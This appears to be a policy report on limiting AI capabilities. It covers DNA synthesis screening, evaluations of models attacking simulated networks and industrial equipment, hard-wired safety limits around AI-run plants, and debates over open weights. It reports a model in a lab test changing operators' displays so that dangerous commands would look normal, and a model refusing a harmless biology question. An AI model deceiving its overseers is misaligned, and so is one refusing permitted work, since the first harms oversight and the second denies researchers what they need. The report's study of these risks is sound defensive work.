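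- Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders with software that the standards institute NIST has checked.
- They must report suspicious orders that they cannot resolve, and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

NIST will write the standards and test suppliers with simulated attacks, whereas the earlier system relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy combines certification, incident reporting and a capability limit, and enforces each more strongly than most AI laws do.

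The policy does not cover private laboratories and companies without federal money. A supplier with some covered customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to. NTI also notes that a later administration could revise the policy and that NIST's work depends on funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that the money would arrive in time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

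Congress could close the gap. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would have the Department of Commerce make screening compulsory, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* reports that the bill would cover all suppliers that sell to American customers and subject them to audits and adversarial tests. A House bill, H.R. 10197, went to committee on 31 August, as Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

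An American law would not bind the whole market either. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends discussing screening in the two countries' AI talks. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more optimistic about the United States acting alone, because foreign suppliers that want American customers might adopt American rules. She also describes parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand.

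*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets a useful target for the funder Sentinel Bio. By 2030, more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply and without much trouble.

### What researchers stand to lose

Scientists already complain about AI models that refuse ordinary questions. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models about a method used to diagnose infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and the refusal cost half as much as one open-weight model's complete answer. A molecular biologist scored the older Claude Opus 5's answer at 75%. The two best answers, both from open-weight models, scored 85%.

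This was one question with one judge, so it is weak evidence of how often such refusals happen. It does show that a filter can inconvenience a scientist without making anyone safer, when a model refuses a harmless question that a free competitor answers well. The competitor's good answer would not justify answering a dangerous question, because an open model that explains a diagnostic method well may still be poor at explaining something harmful.

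Vaccine developers and the scientists who track outbreaks have a more serious objection. They need information about dangerous viruses most urgently during an epidemic, when the argument for restricting it may also be strongest. If a committee took weeks to approve access, people could die as a result. Any system of data levels would need a list of pre-approved laboratories that receive new data immediately in an outbreak.

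The usual reply to these objections is vetted access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a framework from NTI that would match access to a biological tool's level of risk. Harmless tools would stay open, and users of the riskiest ones would have to show who they are and why they need them. Vetting could even improve access to data. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, points out that American biological data sit in separate collections that don't work well together, and proposes a shared system that includes managed access.

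Vetting favours people whom institutions already trust. A large university has a biosafety office that can vouch for its staff, while a small company or a public laboratory in a poor country may have nobody to fill in the forms. DNA screening raises the same problem because it needs software updates and trained staff. The Hindustan Times article on biosecurity suggests that India could provide these services cheaply to laboratories across the Global South, as it has done with digital identity and payments. Governments that demand vetting could also pay for it, set a deadline for each decision and allow appeals.

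Developers could test whether their filters block legitimate questions as well as whether they allow dangerous ones. For instance, they could collect real questions from diagnostic laboratories and vaccine teams, and publish the share that each new model refuses alongside its results on dangerous requests. A filter that blocked one in five routine questions would then count as faulty, and scientists could learn about the problem before using the model.

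## How should AI be limited in and around critical infrastructure?

A water or power company has to deal with outsiders who might use AI to attack it, and with any AI it installs to help run its plant. AI developers can restrict who uses their strongest hacking models, but this may only delay attackers by some months. The company can control its own AI by installing simple protective equipment that the AI cannot change. This works however capable the AI is, provided the equipment is truly separate from it.

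### How well models attack simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In a range called The Last Ones, a model that already has access to a small company's network tries to take it over and steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, so a model gets credit for partial progress.

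In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the results show that both models can carry out such an attack but not which is better at it.

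The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-defended site because nobody monitors the network, it lacks common defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. It is also an office network with no machinery. A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so the failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

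AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Despite its name, it simulates a company doing commercial research, not a power station. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The time of just over five hours given in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) was for its fastest run.

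Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no human defenders, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026), so the results do not show what the public versions will do. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could make the models more effective.

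Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. The simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

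A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on individual tasks for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evasion tasks, compared with 51% for the older model. If that pattern holds outside the laboratory, defenders may gain more from watching their networks closely than from trying to remove every flaw.

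### From the office network to the machinery

Booz Allen, an American consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, tested two leading AI models on real industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the models achieved all eight of the company's attack goals, which included moving a robotic arm. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the network's outer defences to the zone that controls the machinery. The models mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done, but much faster.

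Firewalls and network separation delayed or blocked some actions, and in one test a local control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). In other cases, the models found another route.

The security company Frenos tested whether ten models could plan attacks on water and power systems. The 90% figure in the headline of Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* applies only to the three best commercial models. The best foreign open-weight model produced a workable plan in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American one in 5.2%. Frenos gave the models information about the targets, and some plans left out essential steps or assumed access the attacker did not have.

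There is less evidence that AI has caused physical damage outside laboratories. In the six months before October 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days, but nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI. An attacker in Mexico used AI, mostly Claude, to look for a way into a water utility's control systems, but apparently did not reach them. *Cyber chief*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns of AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years.

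### Who gets the strongest hacking abilities

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It announced the model together with Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI laboratories and other companies. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, starting with vetted businesses in its Daybreak programme, according to Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI ships GPT-6 Astra*. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and users must pass a separate check to use its cybersecurity functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

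Checking a customer's identity does not show whether they are allowed to test a particular network. A vetted consultant could use the model on the network of a company that never agreed to a test, or a thief could take over the consultant's account. Developers could therefore ask for the network owner's consent and keep a record of what the model does there. A utility could register its own systems in advance to avoid delays in an emergency.

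The argument for giving defenders these models is that the skill attackers use to find flaws can also help owners find and repair them. AISI tested this on a test copy of its own research platform. In two weeks, its staff and several frontier models found a number of real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users, and the staff fixed them. This shows that models can help with repairs, but AISI has expert engineers, and the exercise doesn't show how many of the problems ordinary security software would have found.

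A small town's water utility is in a much worse position. It may have one person looking after its computers, with no time to apply for a restricted model and no colleagues to fix the flaws the model finds. Access programmes that start with technology companies and large businesses could therefore widen the gap between well-defended and badly defended infrastructure. The most practical remedy is probably to give access to the makers of pumps, controllers and other equipment that many utilities use, because one fix by a manufacturer can protect hundreds of them. Industry groups such as WaterISAC, which already passes security warnings to American water companies, could then help utilities install the fix.

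Restricting access to the leading models also helps only until open-weight models catch up. Haigh said that open-weight models are four to six months behind, and that abilities comparable to Astra's would probably become available in them during 2027. According to AISI, the gap was six to ten months in 2025. Frenos's results suggest that the gap may be wider for industrial attacks. Utilities can update office computers within a few months, but a treatment works may keep its controllers for twenty years. Tiered access is still worth having, but utilities should use the extra time to protect equipment they can't replace quickly.

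### Keeping a plant safe when AI helps to run it

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as a valve that opens when the pressure in a boiler gets too high. The international standard IEC 61508 grades such protection by safety integrity level (SIL). For protection that is seldom needed, each level is a range for the average probability that the protection fails when it is needed.

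| Level | Probability of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The probability covers the whole chain from the sensor to the valve or switch, so an excellent controller cannot make up for an unreliable sensor. It would be very difficult to show that a large AI model meets one of the higher levels, because nobody can predict all its failures from its design, and testing for the rare ones takes too many trials. The usual solution is to let the AI run the plant within certain limits and have a much simpler, independent system enforce them.

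Suppose a water utility uses an AI to set the pressure of its pumps and save electricity. The pipes can safely withstand 10 bar. Engineers attach a mechanical pressure switch to the main pipe and wire it directly into the pumps' power supply, so that it cuts the power at 8 bar. The switch has no software or network connection, so neither the AI nor an intruder who controls it can change the limit, even if they request 12 bar.

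The switch can still fail. Assume that it has a 1% chance each year of developing a hidden fault, and that the utility tests it once a year. On average, a fault will have existed for half the time between tests, so the probability that the switch is broken when needed is about

0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

That is within SIL 2. If the utility tested the switch only every four years, the probability would rise to 0.01 × 4/2 = 0.02, and the switch would drop to SIL 1.

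Now assume that the AI has a 10% chance each year of raising the pressure to a dangerous level. This is close to what engineers in the process industries have to assume about ordinary control systems. Under a related standard, IEC 61511, they may not claim that a control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless it meets the requirements for safety systems. If the AI and the switch fail independently, the chance of both failing in the same year is

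0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

The switch makes a dangerous overpressure 200 times less likely, even though nobody has improved the AI or understood why it makes mistakes.

The AI could reduce this benefit by running the network too close to the pressure limit. If it triggered the switch four times a year, the utility could expect a dangerous failure about once in 50 years (4 × 0.005 = 0.02 a year). Each time the switch cuts the power, the utility should therefore investigate why the AI let the pressure rise, not just restart the pumps.

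Cutting the power is not always safe either. Stopping large pumps suddenly can send a damaging pressure wave through the pipes. If the pressure then stays too low, dirty water can leak in and firefighters may have no water. The utility would also need surge protection and a basic, non-AI backup controller to restore steady pressure.

### When both protections fail together

Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if the AI and the switch fail independently. A flood could damage both. A technician could also calibrate the AI's sensor and the switch against the same faulty gauge, so that the AI pumps too hard and the switch activates too late.

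Suppose there is a 0.2% chance each year of an event like this. The total risk is then about

0.002 + 0.0005 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400.

This is five times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A switch ten times more reliable would only reduce the risk to about 1 in 490. The utility would reduce it much more by having a different technician set the switch with a different gauge.

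Connecting the protection to a network creates another shared cause of failure, because one intruder may then reach both systems. In 2017, attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. In Booz Allen's laboratory, one model worked out how it might take control of a protective relay, a device that cuts the power after an electrical fault. A networked safety system is easier to monitor and adjust, but that convenience seems a poor reason to expose it to intruders where a simple hard-wired limit would do.

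The nuclear industry learned from a 1983 incident at the Salem plant in New Jersey that a single cause can disable both a safety device and its backup. Either of two circuit breakers should have been able to shut down the reactor automatically, but both failed because of poor maintenance. Operators shut it down by hand about half a minute later. A US rule adopted the following year, 10 CFR 50.62, requires pressurised-water reactors to have backup equipment of a different kind from the shutdown system. If the reactor fails to shut down, this equipment stops the turbine and starts an auxiliary supply of cooling water. A second copy of the shutdown system would not satisfy the rule, since it could fail for the same reason as the first.

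### Guidance and rules for operators

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA is the US agency responsible for protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks. The agencies advise operators to learn how AI can fail, consider whether a particular task needs it, assign responsibility for it, test it and keep it under human oversight. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions in industrial plants.

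One danger they mention is drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the plant changes. The pump AI, for example, might have learned how the network behaved before the town built a new housing estate. Another is that the AI could bypass a safety process. The hard-wired switch would prevent this only for excessive pressure. The guidance is voluntary, and the EU's binding requirements for AI safety components in infrastructure do not start until December 2027.

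American energy companies can also test a model before they install it. The Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have built a platform where companies can upload AI models, attack them and compare how well they resist, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. The platform could help a grid operator choose between models, but it does not test the sensors and switches around them, so the operator would still have to check those on site.

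Mandatory security rules for the North American power grid predate current AI models. Under the reliability standard CIP-007, companies must check for new security updates for the computer systems it covers at least every 35 days. They then have 35 more days to install the updates or plan other protective measures. A flaw could therefore legally remain for ten weeks, while the NCSC now recommends dealing with vulnerabilities within hours. Installing every update that fast would be reckless in a power station, because a faulty update could shut the station down. A better rule might require companies to disconnect or shield a vulnerable system within hours, but give them more time to test the permanent repair.

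### What human approval can and cannot do

Requiring a person to approve whatever an AI does to a power station or water supply can limit only the AI that a company runs itself. In Booz Allen's own tests, the models had to stop and ask before doing anything physical, and this worked because the testers controlled the models. Someone using an AI to attack a plant would leave out that step.

People tend to trust a computer's advice too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, so experience only partly protected them, even in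 their own field. The results may not apply equally to plant operators, and some of the scans may have been hard to read without any suggestion.

If the water utility's operator caught half of the AI's dangerous settings, requiring the operator's approval would halve the risk, while the pressure switch cuts it by a factor of 200. Approval may still be useful for mistakes that no switch can detect, such as restarting a pump while someone is repairing it.

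Having an operator approve every change would also take too much time. An AI that adjusts 20 pumps every ten minutes makes 120 changes an hour, which leaves the operator 30 seconds for each one and no time for other work. People respond too slowly to some emergencies. Britain's nuclear regulator expects protection to be automatic when a fault needs a response within about 30 minutes, and the model in Booz Allen's test took 16 minutes to reach the control zone.

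The operator also has to rely on what the screen shows. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a model was able to change the operators' displays and identified that it could send commands to the machinery at the same time. An operator might then approve a dangerous action because every reading looked normal. At least one gauge for each critical measurement should therefore bypass both the AI and the control network.

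People supervise an AI better when they have few decisions to make and enough time for each. The utility could let the AI change pressures freely between, say, 3 and 6 bar, and require an engineer's approval to widen that range or connect the AI to new equipment. Changing the 8-bar limit should require a visit to the switch and a second person's signature, so that nobody can raise it from a control screen.

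The utility can also measure whether its operators check what they approve. Airports do this with baggage screeners by occasionally adding a picture of a weapon to an X-ray image. A water utility could insert bad recommendations that the system would never carry out, and record how often operators reject them. If operators approve most of these recommendations, the utility should give them fewer decisions or better information, and should not count their approval as a safeguard until the results improve.

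## What are the arguments for and against capability limits?

A water company loses almost nothing by fitting a pressure switch. A limit on what a general-purpose model can do is harder to justify, because many honest users may lose something useful and nobody can be sure what the limit has prevented. Supporters mostly point to harms that nobody can undo. Critics mostly question how much danger a limit removes and who loses out because of it.

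### Harm that comes once and cannot be repaired

The law deals with most harm after it happens. A company that installs a faulty lift compensates the injured and repairs the lift, and other companies learn from the mistake. An engineered pandemic would kill many people, and no company could afford to compensate the surviving victims. Incident reports would help little, because they mainly prevent repeat failures, and no practical number of tests can rule out a rare first failure. This is why California's 2025 expert report urged early action to minimise potentially irreversible harm, as GovTech's *State Releases Frontier AI Policy Study Amid Looming Threat of Federal Limits* explains.

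The best argument against limiting capabilities without evidence is that officials could then restrict almost anything, since anyone can imagine a catastrophe. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with corporate signatories, calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That condition makes sense for fraud but not for a pandemic, where the first demonstrated harm would be the disaster itself. Limits meant to prevent irreversible harm should therefore still require evidence, but test results and near misses should be enough.

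Attackers also have an advantage in numbers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, describe it for cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only one flaw and a defender has to deal with all of them. Suppose 1,000 people try to cause a disaster, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of success (both numbers are invented). The chance that at least one succeeds is

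1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

If 1,000 people tried to cause serious harm with an AI system, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 63%. A limit that halved each person's chance would reduce this only to 39%. But if ten people tried, the chance would be about 1% without any limit.

The argument therefore depends heavily on how many people would try. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem. He suggests that this may be because doing so is less profitable than cyberattacks, but he also calls for humility because there are few precedents. The record is a good reason not to assume thousands of attackers. It is weaker evidence about a future in which a model supplies the skill, because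 difficulty, rather than lack of interest, may have stopped some people.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues were the first to state the critics' main argument in full. They were writing about open-weight models, but their reasoning applies to any capability limit. They argue that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with search engines, older software or other models. A model that repeats a textbook adds almost no danger, even if its answer looks alarming.

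They propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show what the model adds.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They found, for example, that *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes the cyber threat clearly but gives no evidence of how much open models add to it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study does not show that the risk is low.

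They reached opposite conclusions in two cases they worked through themselves. Open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. The added risk was considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt an open model to depict a particular person, and there were already victims. The first conclusion is no longer reliable, since it dates from early 2024, long before models could take over a simulated company network.

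The method's weak point is the choice of baseline. If developers compare each model only with the one before it, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Ten releases that each made an attacker 10% more likely to succeed would multiply the attacker's chances by 1.1^10, or about 2.6, even though no single increase looked serious. A regulator could avoid this by comparing every model with the tools available on one fixed date.

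The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools, and that a comparison on the day of release can't settle how much harm will follow, because people keep modifying open models. It also cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose stronger reasoning made misuse more practical for anyone who got around its safeguards.

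Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, and low marginal risk is a strong argument against restricting information that is already easy to find and use. But when no one has measured it, a regulator does not know whether a new ability is dangerous, so the lack of measurements favours neither side.

### How long before open models catch up?

Even if a limit removes real danger, the benefit may not last, because an open-weight model with the same ability may appear within months. The table combines estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up, drawn from *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

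| Who measured | Period or date of estimate | Abilities | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

These figures may make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, thought GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in AISI's tests, was still significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the best closed American models. Kimi K3, which replaced it as the leading open model, also trailed them by a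 wide margin, according to The Decoder.

AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities and says they do not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A regulator therefore cannot use any of the figures in the table to estimate how long a limit on biological abilities would last.

An open model can be dangerous without matching the best closed model. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) anticipated this kind of problem, stating that models behind the frontier might one day need further legislation.

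Supporters of limits reply that a few months are useful, and AISI describes the delay as preparation time for defenders. How useful it is depends on how long the defence takes. A six-month head start is enough if defenders can repair the dangerous flaws before it ends, but it covers only a sixth of the time they need if they have to spend three years developing and distributing a vaccine. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects defence against an engineered virus to take several years at best.

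A short delay is therefore most useful against software flaws that people can fix quickly. In biology, where the harm is hardest to undo, a limit on closed models alone would probably stop working too early. It would have to cover open models as well, or give governments time to strengthen physical controls such as checks on DNA orders.

### Honest users and defenders

Capability limits can also hinder the people they are meant to protect. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Philip Rathle, an executive at the software company Neo4j, said in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* that Hugging Face had turned to open models because it couldn't access frontier models that were capable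 enough.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated. He told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot. Both may be right, since Hugging Face employs many AI specialists and most hospitals employ none. The case is a good argument for giving defenders fast access to restricted models, but a weaker one for giving everyone the same access, because most potential victims could not have used it as Hugging Face did.

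How much a capability limit burdens ordinary users depends mainly on how broad it is. The online bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews. A ban on open weights would take away that saving, while a limit on help with making viruses would not, though it could hinder a vaccine laboratory.

### Who holds the restricted abilities

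When an AI capability is limited, someone usually still has it, whether a developer, a government or a list of approved customers. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a "superintelligent lawyer", that person would win cases they deserved to lose, whereas courts would become fairer if everybody had one. He thinks the same is true of cybersecurity, because people with equally good tools could find and repair flaws in their own systems.

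A government that controls access to AI models can exclude whole populations. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. A foreign researcher would have lost access despite having done nothing wrong. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* presents open weights as a tool that activists need against authoritarian governments. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* describes government restriction as a greater danger, for now, than the security risk of open models.

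Companies can also benefit from restrictions. According to Fortune (2026), the investor David Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", by which he means frightening governments into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Amodei denies wanting to ban open models, and speaks favourably of proposals that would exempt less capable models built by startups and universities. Such an exemption would answer only part of the charge, because a company about to overtake Anthropic would still face the rules.

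The comparison with lawyers is flawed because sharing an ability creates a balance only if it helps people defend themselves about as much as it helps them attack. Two lawyers can argue against each other, but a second person with a dangerous virus doesn't protect anyone from the first. Open weights also disperse power less than their supporters sometimes suggest. Kapoor and colleagues think open weights are unlikely to make the market for chips and computing power less concentrated, and users of open models need those too.

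The worry about concentrated power seems decisive against broad limits that leave a few companies with much better science, software and advice than everyone else. It is a weaker argument against withholding a small set of abilities with little peaceful use. Cyber abilities are the hardest case because whoever keeps them can use them for both attack and defense.

### Rivals abroad

Zuckerberg advises particular caution about limits if other countries do not adopt them. China is the obvious example. Chinese laboratories are already the world's default source of open-weight models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, and President Xi Jinping publicly favours openness over restriction (Fortune, 2026). If American companies withheld a capability that Chinese companies gave away, attackers would switch to the Chinese models, and honest customers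 might too.

Part of the answer is to restrict access to things that rivals can't easily replace. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China and to stop industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. He thinks distillation keeps Chinese models within a few months of American ones. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

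Governments may also have a shared interest in some limits. A pandemic would kill people in China as well as in the United States, so Amodei considers limited cooperation on biology possible. Governments have no such shared interest in limiting military and commercial abilities. The existence of rivals is therefore a strong argument against long unilateral limits on abilities that others have or will soon have. But it does not justify releasing an ability first, since that would give up whatever delay was available.

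### Should the law regulate uses instead?

Many critics would rather punish harmful uses of AI than restrict its capabilities. A law against a particular use affects only the people who break it, while a capability limit affects everyone. Such a law can also work when restricting the capability is no longer feasible. For example, many models that produce fake sexual images run on a phone or laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to stop the models from spreading. They think authorities can still act against the distribution of the images and of models tailored to make them.

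But the threat of punishment would hardly deter someone prepared to start a pandemic, and enforcement would begin only after people had died.

Laws against harmful uses are therefore better for discrimination, fraud and most privacy violations, where a court can order a remedy and the same capability has many good uses. Limits on capabilities are easier to defend where the harm is irreversible, offenders are hard to deter and honest users lose little, but few capabilities meet all three conditions.

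### A model with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows which of these disagreements matter most. Suppose that an ability adds a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the cost:

0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion a year.

A limit that worked perfectly would be worth $10 billion a year. If open models matched the restricted ability after six months, the limit would be worth only $5 billion. If it also prevented only 60% of the harm during those months, its value would fall to $3 billion. A critic might accept every other assumption but think the catastrophe is a hundred times less likely.

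| | Supporter's estimate | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of catastrophe per year | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Value of a perfect limit over one year | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Value if open models catch up after six months | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Value if the limit also works 60% of the time | $3 billion | $30 million |

Now suppose that the limit costs honest users $500 million in lost work and delayed research, another invented figure. The supporter would get six times as much benefit as cost, while the critic would pay almost $17 for each dollar of benefit. The limit breaks even at

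$500 million ÷ ($10 trillion × 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.00017,

or a chance of about 1 in 6,000 a year.

In this example, the disagreement about the probability matters more than the other disputes because it changes the limit's value a hundredfold. Raising the limit's effectiveness from 30% to 90% would triple its value. If open models needed four months to catch up instead of seven, the supporter's figure would be $2 billion instead of $3.5 billion.

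Nobody has measured the annual probability of such a catastrophe, and the historical record is too short to estimate it. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that it was below 1 in 6,000 would take about 18,000 years without a catastrophe. Researchers can measure some of the factors that determine it, such as how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory, but they can't run a trial to find out how many people would want to cause a disaster.

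### What the calculation leaves out

An expected-value calculation treats a 0.1% chance of losing $10 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $10 billion. A society could reasonably pay more than that to avoid the risk, because it can recover from losing $10 billion but might not fully recover from losing $10 trillion. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, although the average customer pays in more than they get back.

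Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent. The most capable attackers are probably the most likely both to get around a limit and to succeed afterwards. A limit that stops 60% of attackers could therefore prevent much less than 60% of the danger, because it would mainly stop the less capable ones.

The total does not show who gains and who loses. A patient whose treatment arrives a year late bears a large burden for a small reduction in everyone else's risk. The total also doesn't account for a government's power to decide who may use a technology. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge related gaps in their own method, which doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

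Because a government can lift a mistaken limit but cannot recall published weights, there is reason to delay releasing a model's weights if better evidence is likely to arrive soon. This is a poor reason to delay indefinitely, because some of the harm from delay is also irreversible, including the deaths of patients whom a faster discovery would have saved.

### Who takes which position

Few of the organisations involved defend either unlimited release or a general ban.

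| Who | Position |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed; no ban on open weights |
| Meta | Wide access for individuals and great caution about limits; government access to unfinished models so that officials can find and fix security flaws early |
| OpenAI, Google, Hugging Face, Mozilla and EleutherAI, as signatories of the July letter | Open weights carry real risks, but governments should not prohibit them |
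| Biosecurity researchers, including Bloomfield, Black and colleagues | Graded access to newly created biological data |
| Cato Institute | Security concerns should not lead the government to favour closed models over open ones |
| UK government, through AISI | Releasing dangerous abilities is irreversible; several partial safeguards together can reduce the risk |
| US federal government | Voluntary review of some closed models for cyber risk, which reportedly leaves out open ones; the June restriction on foreign users |
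| California's outgoing administration | State standards and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency |

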